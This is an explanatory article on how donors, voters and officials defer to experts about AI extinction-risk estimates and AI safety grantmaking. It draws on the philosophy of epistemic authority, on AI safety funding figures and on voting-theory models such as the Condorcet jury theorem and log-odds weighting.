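# How non-experts defer to experts on AI risk and research funding

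## What it means to defer to an expert on AI risk or funding

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many donors, voters and officials who influence the field cannot judge its technical arguments, so they rely on experts. For example, a donor with $100,000 to give might receive proposals from two research groups working on alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One group wants to train one AI model to detect when another is lying. The other wants to work out mathematically when an AI agent would let its operators switch it off. Both proposals are well written and come with good references, but one repeats an approach that several other teams have tried and dropped, and a lay reader could not tell which one from the documents.

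The donor needs help deciding whether to give to AI safety at all, instead of buying malaria nets, and which of the two proposals to fund. The first decision depends partly on a risk estimate, which is a stated probability that AI causes a defined catastrophe by a given date, such as a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100. People in the field often call their own estimate "P(doom)", though they do not all mean the same thing by doom. The second is a funding decision, which even a perfect risk estimate would not settle. The donor could therefore take a probability from one person and let someone else choose the grant. The donor can discard a bad estimate later but cannot recover $100,000 paid to the weaker group.

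### Deference, delegation and calibration

Deference means adopting another person's judgement, or moving towards it, because of who they are and without checking their reasons. It comes in degrees. If a donor would have put the risk at 2% but settles on 6% after hearing a respected researcher say 10%, the donor has deferred halfway. If the researcher had given an argument that the donor followed and accepted, the same move to 6% would count as learning. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a layperson who finds a technical argument convincing is usually also trusting that no specialist has a rebuttal.

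Delegation means giving another person the power to make a decision on one's behalf, such as a vote or a grant. It does not require deference. The donor might give the $100,000 to a fund manager they think is too fond of theory, because they have a job and no time to choose grants themselves. The donor can also defer to a grantmaker without delegating, by copying the grantmaker's published list of favourite projects and sending the cheques personally. They can then change their mind until the cheques are sent.

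The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* defines the term as a belief formed without deferring to others, and contrasts it with an "all-things-considered" belief, which allows for deference. In the example, the donor's estimate of 2% before hearing from anyone is the independent impression, and 6% is the all-things-considered belief. The entry traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, where a reader named Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's.

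The distinction matters most to the person deferring. Suppose the donor asks five people in the field and all say 10%. If each worked it out alone, the donor has five pieces of evidence. If four took the number from the fifth, the donor has closer to one, and will find that out only if the experts keep track of both figures and say which one they are reporting.

One way to judge a figure like the 10% is to check the calibration of the person who gave it, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 20% chance, about two should happen. But even if those chances are correct and the events are independent, exactly two will happen only about 30% of the time, and none will happen about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Judging calibration properly therefore takes dozens of resolved forecasts, preferably hundreds. A forecaster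 can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Nobody can check an expert's track record on the catastrophes that matter here, because such an event happens at most once. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 5%. The first gives survival an 80% chance and the second gives it 95%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by 4 to 1, but nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Either way, the evidence would come too late for a donor who has to decide this year. The donor can look at the expert's record on questions that resolve sooner and more often, but must then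 assume that skill on those questions carries over to extinction risk.

### Who defers, and to whom

Small donors are one group of non-expert stakeholders, people who have money, a vote or an office that bears on AI risk but lack the technical knowledge to judge the arguments alone. Wealthy funders face the same problem with larger sums, though they can afford to hire staff to work on it. Members of the AI safety community, and of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, defer when they choose careers as well as when they give. *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) describes frequent conversations with highly involved members who deferred on which cause to work on and which career to pursue, without having looked into either themselves. Joey linked the habit to the movement's roots in charity evaluation, which is based on the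 premise that a full-time team will do better than a typical donor. Office holders include trustees with a say over who runs an AI company and legislators who vote on rules for AI models. They aren't spending their own money, and their choice of expert affects other people.

The people on the receiving end know different things:

- Machine learning researchers build and study the models. They know what current systems can do and how training works, and nothing in that job trains a person to put a probability on an unprecedented event.
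- AI safety researchers know the arguments for and against catastrophe in the most detail. Many of them also entered the field because they already found those arguments persuasive, so their average estimate would probably be high whatever the truth.
- Superforecasters are generalist forecasters chosen for a record of accurate short-term predictions. They have a track record of the kind that calibration requires, though mostly on elections, wars and prices.
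- Professional grantmakers decide which projects get philanthropic money, and much of what they know concerns people.

This last kind of knowledge is easy to underrate. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers adviser whose main funder is also the field's largest, separates how much good a project would do if carried out well from how well the team is likely to carry it out. Subject expertise helps much more with judging the plan than with judging the team. According to the guide, evidence of a good team includes a record of hiring people who turned out well or forming partnerships that worked, which a brilliant alignment researcher may lack. So a donor who finds someone with a well-argued risk estimate has not necessarily found someone who can choose between the two proposals.

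Grantmakers also defer to experts. According to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker may need a crash course in American tort law for one application and in the European labour market for another, and will call specialists for help. When the specialists disagree, the grantmaker has to decide whose opinion to trust. Donors face the same problem, though grantmakers have far more context and practice.

### What the person who delegates cannot see

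Economists call the difficulty of delegating a decision the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the donor) gives a task to an agent (the grantmaker) but cannot fully observe the agent's ability, effort, or motives. If the donor could observe all of these, choosing a grantmaker would be easy. But the donor delegated because they lacked knowledge, and they would need much of that knowledge to judge the grantmaker.

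Non-experts have difficulty judging an AI safety grantmaker's competence. The work is less quantitative than in some other charitable fields, and according to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers mostly use some mix of personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the outcomes of similar past grants. Outsiders can check little of this. Failed grants are also weak evidence of incompetence, because many funders deliberately back projects that are unlikely to succeed and expect a few great successes to make up for the rest, so even a good grantmaker may well have a string of disappointing grants.

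It is just as hard for a non-expert to observe how much effort an expert put into a decision. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update from the field's largest funder, reports that the funder approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. A typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient has sensible reasons for this, since decisions are made closer to the people with the most context and applicants wait less. Twelve days may well have been enough, but an outsider who knows only the timing and the amount can't tell how carefully the grant was assessed.

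The agent's interests can also differ from the donor's, even when the agent is honest. A grantmaker may have trained with an applicant, hope to work at one of the organisations applying, hold shares in an AI company, or care about different things. For example, a grantmaker who thinks the main danger is a small group seizing power through AI will fund different work from one who fears losing control of AI systems, and a donor who never asked will not know which view their grantmaker holds.

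The grantmaker is in turn the principal of everyone who applies. Applicants supply much of the information about their own projects and may skew it to improve their chances, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and neutral specialists. Applicants may also flatter grantmakers. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to believe positive feedback when people might be giving it because of their position of power. The donor with $100,000 is therefore exposed to the hidden motives of both the grantmaker and the applicants.

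Funders can still overrule the grantmakers they employ or stop funding whole areas. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, stopped funding some of the causes Coefficient worked on. But 80,000 Hours notes that funders typically know less about the field than their grantmakers and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. Their veto is therefore better at protecting their own values than the quality of the research.

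The donor's practical choices are already mostly choices among agents. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform where projects raise money publicly, lists who accepts outside donations and at what size. Coefficient is looking for people who give more than $250,000 a year, which rules this donor out. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, opens its private funds to those giving over $100,000, a threshold this donor misses by one dollar. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, asks that donors have some real chance of giving $50,000 in a round. It uses a version of the S-Process, in which evaluators and funders state how much they value each further dollar to a project and software calculates the grants. The donor could also use Manifund to back a project directly or to give to a regrantor, who makes grants from a donated budget on their own judgement.

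### How much money there is, and how few people allocate it

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in total in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
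| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million | 11 |

These figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. A few of the 2026 figures are weakly sourced. Longview's comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and as of 1 November the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, had not published a list of the grants behind its estimate. Still, funding has clearly grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 (a narrower count than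 Manifund's), and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Most of this money comes from very few fortunes. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and a little over half of what the thirteen expect to give in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had supplied most of what Coefficient has given away. It is taking on other donors, and directed over $200 million from them in 2025 across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The investor Jaan Tallinn was long the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz joined its main round as a second funder in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the round recommended.

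The staff column adds up to about 140 people, or some $13 million per person, including a share of the operations and communications staff. At Coefficient, only 43 people work on the AI grant teams themselves. There are also part-timers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve evaluators in 2026 and lets about 40 other people approve fast grants from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each, while Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators. Even counting them, no more than about 200 people allocate nearly all the philanthropic money in AI safety. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint.

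Much more money may be coming. The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put its charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts at about $144 billion at the 23 November share price. That excludes the seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity, which is not legally binding. All of it is for charity in general, and nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how large the organisation might become as a result, since the donors are a collection of individuals. Some are engineers who could judge the two alignment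 proposals far better than the donor with $100,000 can, but most of them would also have to defer to others on whether a new think tank will influence a legislature.

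## Philosophical accounts of when a non-expert should defer

A donor who takes a risk estimate on trust believes it without having the evidence for it. Much of traditional philosophy treats that as a failing, on the grounds that a rational person thinks for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it can be rational. Suppose a layperson has no evidence for a claim but has good reason to think that a researcher has good evidence for it, for example because the researcher has studied the question for years. According to Hardwig, the layperson then has good reason to believe the claim, even if they could not do the research, judge its quality or follow an explanation of it.

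Hardwig's main argument for deferring is that nobody has the time or talent to check everything they believe, so a person who insisted on doing so would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. This applies to scientists too. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years. Many of those authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

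On this view, a layperson may raise objections but has to let the experts decide whether they are any good. The layperson may still refuse to defer because of doubts about an expert's honesty, for example if the expert has a stake in the outcome, habitually covers for colleagues, or is under pressure from others in the field. Hardwig thought such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

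It is unclear how far this applies to AI risk. Hardwig counted people as experts because of their sustained inquiry, and he expected them to do better than laypeople on questions where such inquiry is necessary and effective. Years of work on neural networks may not count as effective inquiry into the chance of human extinction. Hardwig also conceded that when the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose between them on non-rational grounds. The donor with $100,000 can suspend belief but must still decide how to use the money, because buying malaria nets is also a choice.

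### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001) was more hopeful in *Experts*. He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices usually can't judge the arguments directly, because only someone in the field can tell whether the premises are true. But they can watch experts debate, and if one rebuts every point while the other leaves the replies unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman called this a delicate matter, since a quick and polished answer may only show practice at debating.

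A debate from 2008 shows how little a novice might learn from scoring experts' rebuttals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who did as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could destroy humanity, argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights, with little need for computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) points out that AI progress since then has taken enormous amounts of both. A novice scoring the debate in 2008 would not have had that evidence.

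How much a novice can learn from agreement among experts depends on how they came to agree. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in a field and 40% of the false ones. Hearing the expert endorse a claim should double a novice's odds that it is true, since 80/40 = 2. Goldman measured what a second expert's agreement adds by dividing the chance that the second agrees with the first when the claim is true by the chance that they agree when it is false. For an equally good expert who worked separately, that is another factor of 2. For a disciple who believes whatever a guru believes, both chances are 100%, so the factor is 1 and the novice learns nothing from the disciple's agreement. The factor is also 1 for a follower who copies the guru only 40% of the time, provided the copying has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

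A second expert's opinion counts only if that expert might have caught the first one's mistake, either by doing separate research or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasons before accepting them. Goldman concluded that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group who follow their leaders. Someone outside AI safety can rarely tell which kind of group they are looking at.

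Goldman saw credentials as another form of agreement, so they have a similar weakness. A degree shows that the people who awarded it think the holder has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can tell whether a research proposal repeats an approach that others have dropped, but nobody awards a degree for estimating the chance of extinction. A post at an AI safety organisation is closer to such a credential, but the people who hire for it mostly think the risk is serious already, so the post is poor evidence on whether they are right.

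To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cited a study of cancer drugs by Friedberg and colleagues (1999), in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence helps most when only one of two rival experts has something to gain. In AI, company staff may own shares and safety researchers may depend on grants, so a novice can find a motive on either side. Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares, which outsiders find harder to spot. For instance, a research community may habitually overstate its evidence to attract funding, and a novice would not discover this by consulting more of its members.

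Alvin Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Only someone with special knowledge can now predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, for example, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Novices can check an astronomer's past predictions in the same way without learning astronomy, and can then extend some trust to people the astronomer trained or vouches for. They can't check predictions of extinction from AI this way, but forecasting studies have begun to collect predictions about nearer-term events.

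None of the five tests helps a donor much in choosing between estimates of a 5% and a 20% risk of extinction. But Goldman also separated the main questions of a field from secondary questions about what evidence exists and how the leading researchers have responded to it. Experts can be reliable on the secondary questions while disagreeing completely on the main ones. A donor can reasonably trust an AI safety researcher's account of which arguments have serious rebuttals and still doubt the researcher's estimate of the risk.

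### Whether an expert's view replaces one's own reasons

A donor who has found a suitable expert still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argued that they should set it aside. If a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons. They still have those reasons but should stop counting them. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

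The best-known argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a layperson gets 70, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, of which the expert gets 27 right and the layperson 7. If the layperson always follows the expert, they score 90. If they keep their own answer in a random half of the disagreements, they gain 3.5 right answers and lose 13.5, which lowers their score to 80.

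Zagzebski cited experiments on rats and people to support this. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green only 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replied that people have better options than always following the expert, such as following the expert except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful. In the case above, suppose the layperson overrules the expert on the five disagreements where they feel surest, and is right on four of them. They then score 93, which is better than the expert. This policy beats always deferring whenever the layperson is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the expert. But they are right in only about a fifth of their disagreements overall,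 so their feeling of certainty would have to be a very good guide to when they are right, and on a technical question about AI it probably isn't.

Another of Lackey's objections was that someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge the group's leaders to be authorities, and pre-emption would then make it rational to believe them. She also asked how anyone could notice that an authority had said something absurd after setting aside all their other evidence. Zagzebski answered that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life will trust their own judgement about pills more than their judgement that the doctor is an authority. Lackey thinks this sounds like weighing the evidence.

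Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrower form of pre-emption, in which an expert's view displaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's own field. A patient needs no medical knowledge to see that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second, so the expert's view does not displace that objection. Grundmann also points out that true claims can sound absurd. A rope tied tightly around the equator and then lengthened by 12 metres would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round (12/2π), but most people guess that it would still lie almost flat. Many people find the idea of AI killing everyone absurd when they first hear it, and on Grundmann's account that reaction alone is weak evidence against it.

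The objection most relevant to AI risk is that pre-emption does not help when two authorities contradict each other. The layperson cannot adopt both views, and choosing the better-supported one requires weighing one against the other. Zagzebski accepted that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete, but did not work out how a layperson should apply them.

Lackey preferred to treat experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Juries treat expert witnesses this way, and hear them from both sides. A good adviser must be reasonably reliable, but should also explain things clearly, listen and answer questions. A novice can judge these last three qualities even when they cannot tell who is right. Relying on them is risky, because some people explain false things very well.

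Lackey's account is more useful for spotting people who are only passing on someone else's view. She imagined a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague said so, without having seen any of the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist can't answer the patient's questions about it, so Lackey argued that the specialist is in no position to assert it as an expert. People in the AI safety community who say "10%" because a colleague did are in the same position. A donor can often identify them by asking what would change their estimate.

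### Adopting a probability or moving towards it

A non-expert can defer to an expert's probability fully or partly. A reader commenting on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) noted that in formal epistemology, deferring to someone can mean adopting their probability outright, while effective altruists often mean only that they move towards it. The donor who started at 2% would end at the expert's 10% in the first sense, but might stop at 6% in the second. Deferring can also make someone less worried, as when a person who starts at 30% adopts the same expert's 10%.

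The reader recommended that people with no earlier evidence on the question instead multiply their odds by the expert's. Multiplying the donor's odds of 1 to 49 (2%) by the expert's odds of 1 to 9 (10%) gives 1 to 441, or about 0.2%, so hearing a worried expert would make the donor less worried than either of them had been. This happens because the method treats any probability below 50% as evidence against the claim, which makes sense if the expert started at 50% and the evidence brought them down to 10%.

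But suppose the expert started at 1% and the evidence brought them up to 10%. Their odds rose elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. A donor who had none of that evidence should multiply their own odds by eleven too, which takes them from 2% to about 18%. The same report of 10% can therefore justify moving down to 0.2% or up past the expert's figure, depending on where the expert started. Hardly anyone who states a P(doom) says where they started, so most donors can do little better than settle somewhere between the two figures.

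### The argument over modesty in effective altruism

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the strongest case for deference within effective altruism. Lewis argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than the view of any other equally capable person, and that in practice they should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would believe.

In the central example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After sharing all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, having no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argued that Adam should say 60% as well, because being Adam doesn't make him more likely to be right. If Adam added a bit for the leaf shapes he finds convincing, he would be counting them twice, because his 80% already includes them.

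The case for deferring gets stronger with more people. If individual guesses scatter around the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times as accurate as one guess. Lewis compared a layperson's brain to a sundial and experts' brains to an atomic clock. By this analogy, a layperson who can find out what the experts think should ignore their own guess.

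Lewis asks people who think they have spotted the experts' bias how they themselves are better. An amateur economist may be just as ideological as the professionals and also know less. Lewis thinks someone with a new argument should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

It is hard to apply this to AI risk because the non-expert must first choose the experts. Lewis's rule is to find the plausible expert class and have little confidence in any answer if its members disagree. Machine learning researchers, AI safety researchers and superforecasters are all plausible classes, and a donor's choice among them largely determines the answer. Lackey noted that where experts disagree widely, people often disagree just as much about who the experts are. Averaging a group's views also does not remove a bias that all its members share, such as the worry that leads many people to join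 AI safety.

A commenter on a shorter version of Lewis's essay pointed out that experts on knowledge might reject strong modesty, in which case modest people should reject it too. Lewis cannot consistently ignore what those experts think, though the objection doesn't show that modesty is wrong.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly treating human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought this was frightening some people, especially newcomers, more than the evidence justified. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He didn't object to deference in general.

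Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the debate with Hanson he suggested that AI might plausibly raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that he recalls assigning at the time.

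Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples in this list because they looked bad, that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first prediction, and that some of the later ones depend on disputed judgements about how good an argument was. Goldman's test requires knowing how often someone is wrong, which a selection of misses can't show, although it can show that they are capable of great overconfidence. After a long discussion, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly.

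Some of the people who replied agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but they would correct for this instead of giving him less weight than better-calibrated researchers. They said that on very large questions, experts are most useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that original thinkers are worth more here than cautious ones with few new ideas. Others answered that being innovative doesn't make someone's probabilities trustworthy. Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind. Someone deciding which research directions to look into might learn a lot from Yudkowsky even if his estimate of the risk is far too high, while someone who only wants a probability should care mainly about calibration.

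### Counting the same opinion ten times

Clarke suspected that few people who state AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive, had worked them out for themselves. Everyone might be updating on everyone else's views as if they were independent, when they all came from the same ten or so people. Clarke launched a survey to find out whom people deferred to. He thought the same concern applied to P(doom) estimates.

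Suppose a donor whose independent impression is 2% hears ten people say 20%. The donor follows Lewis's rule and gives each independent opinion equal weight, including their own. If the ten people reached their figures separately, the donor should settle on about 18% ((2 + 10 × 20)/11). If nine of them copied the tenth, only two opinions are independent, and the donor should settle on 11%.

Mistaking copies for independent opinions also makes the donor hold the estimate too firmly. If a typical individual estimate is off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent ones will be off by only about 3, but the average of ten copies will still be off by 10. If another well-informed person then tells the donor 5%, a donor who has counted correctly moves from 11% to 9%, while one who has made the mistake moves only from 18.4% to 17.3% and is further from where they should be than they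 realise. Clarke worried that people would come to think the question was more or less settled because they kept hearing the same answer.

Ten independent estimates of 20% can justify an estimate far above 20%. Suppose each person started at 10% and then found a different piece of evidence that raised their estimate to 20%. Each piece multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. If the pieces are independent, someone who combined all ten would multiply the original odds by about 3,300 and reach 99.7%. In AI safety, the ten people have probably read many of the same papers, so the right estimate will be much closer to the simple average. But a donor can't know how much closer without asking what evidence each estimate is based on.

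Copied opinions can be right. One person who commented on Clarke's post recalled more than a dozen people in 2018 saying that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, which they said they had heard from smart people they trusted. The commenter asked a couple of them, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. The forecast was good, but the people who repeated it added only the impression of a consensus.

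### Why it helps to report independent impressions

The simplest remedy is for people to report their independent impression separately from their final view. Lewis thought the independent impression was usually more helpful to publish, even though people should act on their final view.

For example, suppose Adam's estimate is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, and Adam moves to 60% because of hers. If he reports only the 60%, an outsider who averages the two reports gets 50%, while averaging the original estimates would give 60%. The outsider has given Beatrice's opinion three quarters of the weight, because it counted once in her own report and again in Adam's.

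Clarke also asked people to name their sources. Someone might say they defer to a particular researcher who seems to have thought about the question most, or that they spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into that researcher's model. Either is more useful to a listener than "median 2040". A donor collecting estimates could ask each person for both figures and the names behind them. This takes a few minutes and may show that ten opinions come from only three sources.

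The two figures are harder to keep apart than it sounds, and one commenter warned that they blend together over time. Even a technical argument that seems to stand on its own has been filtered by the person presenting it. Someone who believes in short timelines may not mention the best objections, or may not know them.

### What deferring costs

Even when deferring gives a person a more accurate belief, they lose the chance to learn something. Lackey pointed out that people who let an authority replace their own reasons have no need to hear opposing views or to think about how new evidence fits. If they later find that the authority was unreliable, they have no reasons of their own to rely on. A donor who has adopted someone's 10% estimate of AI risk without asking why will not know whether the next big AI result should raise or lower it.

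Deferring also has a downside for everyone else. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one after another, with each person mixing their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. In these unpublished simulations, more deference made the crowd slower to reach the right answer, because it gives early observations more weight. If everyone gives half the weight to the earlier average, the first person's observation still makes up about 11% of the crowd's average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% if nobody deferred. Each person who defers may well make a better guess, but they also contribute less of their own observation to the average that later people will use.

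How much the AI safety field loses when someone defers depends a lot on who is deferring. A donor with $100,000 is unlikely to find a flaw in a famous argument, so the field loses little if they take someone's word for it. Early-career researchers might find one, and if they defer to the same few people as everyone else, those people lose some of their best potential critics.

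## Mathematical models of delegating a vote to an expert

Mathematicians and economists have worked out how much a group gains or loses when its members defer, at least for votes between two options. Suppose five people pool their money and must choose between the two alignment proposals, one of which is better. Four are donors who would each pick the better proposal 60% of the time, and the fifth is a researcher who would pick it 80% of the time. They could all vote, leave the decision to the researcher, or choose something in between.

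### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result on such votes in 1785. It assumes that voters are all equally likely to be right, are right more than half the time, and are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the more people vote, the more likely the majority is to be right (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

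If donors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68.3% of the time, among seventeen 80.1%, and among 101 about 98%. Seventeen donors therefore do about as well as the researcher alone. Larger groups do better because their share of correct votes is nearly always close to 60%, so it rarely falls below half.

The same logic works against voters who are wrong more often than right. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that adding such voters makes the majority less reliable, and its chance of being right falls towards zero. Seventeen donors who are each right 40% of the time would choose the better proposal by majority vote only about 20% of the time. Donors could easily do this badly on the two alignment proposals if the one that repeats a failed approach also reads better to outsiders.

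Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover the group of five, because the researcher is more likely to be right than each donor. If everyone votes, the majority is right when the researcher and at least two donors are right (0.8 × 0.821), or when the researcher is wrong but at least three donors are right (0.2 × 0.475). This gives the majority about a 75.2% chance of being right. The group would do better to let the researcher decide, since the researcher has an 80% chance of being right.

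### Weighting votes by log odds

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that the best way to count independent votes is to weight each one by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. This weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the researcher prefers proposal A, all four donors prefer B, and nobody had reason to favour either beforehand. If A is better, the researcher is right and all four donors are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4⁴, or 2.0%. If B is better, the researcher is wrong and all four donors are right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%. B is therefore more likely to be the better proposal. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, explains that the best voting rule makes this comparison for every possible split of votes and picks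 the proposal that is more likely to be better.

The researcher's odds of being right are 4 (0.8/0.2), and each donor's are 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The group should multiply the odds of the voters on each side and choose the side with the larger product. If four donors vote together against the researcher, their product is 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, which beats the researcher's 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can get the same result by adding up votes, each weighted by the logarithm of the voter's odds.

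The researcher's weight is 1.39 and each donor's is 0.41, so the researcher's vote is worth about 3.4 donors' votes. The researcher's choice wins unless all four donors vote against it. This raises the group's accuracy to about 80.5%, only half a percentage point better than leaving the decision to the researcher. The donors overrule the researcher in fewer than 5% of decisions, and are right in only 56% of those. With eight donors, weighted voting is 82.3% accurate, compared with 78.0% for a simple majority.

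The weights also help decide whom to invite. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan proved that adding two people to a group that decides by simple majority makes the group more accurate if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. Two donors have a combined weight of 0.81, below the researcher's 1.39, and adding them to a researcher deciding alone would lower accuracy from 80% to 74.4%. The newcomers would each have to be right more than two thirds of the time to improve on the researcher's accuracy.

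### What correlated mistakes do

These figures assume that the donors make independent mistakes. If all four take their opinion from the same blog post, they are right together 60% of the time and wrong together 40%. They outvote the researcher in a simple majority vote, so the group's accuracy falls from 75.2% to 60%. Log-odds weights don't help if the group still counts four separate opinions, because the donors' combined weight of 1.62 also beats the researcher's 1.39. The group should instead treat the four as one voter with a weight of 0.41, which leaves the decision to the researcher.

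The damage can be much greater in a large group. Strnad gives an example with 3,000 voters who are each right 52.5% of the time and one who is right 73.1% of the time. If all the voters are independent, the group is right 99.7% of the time. If the 3,000 all rely on one source and the group doesn't correct for this, it is right only 52.5% of the time. Even eleven people who share a source would outvote the better-informed voter.

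Voters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that a secret ballot stops people from influencing one another's votes but not from relying on the same evidence, concepts and methods. Suppose the published evidence on the two proposals is helpful 75% of the time and misleading the rest, and each donor has a 70% chance of being right when it helps and a 30% chance when it misleads. Each donor is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of seventeen donors is now right only 73% of the time, and no number of donors can do better than 75%, because a larger group is more likely to choose wrongly when the evidence misleads. A consensus among a thousand AI risk researchers who have read the same papers may therefore be little more reliable than a consensus among fifty.

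### Liquid democracy and the expert who knows too much

Liquid democracy lets each member of a group vote directly or pass their vote to a delegate. The delegate can pass it on again, so if Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. In principle, this lets a group give an expert more weight without anyone having to calculate log odds. But members can usually only delegate their whole vote, and those who do stop contributing what they know.

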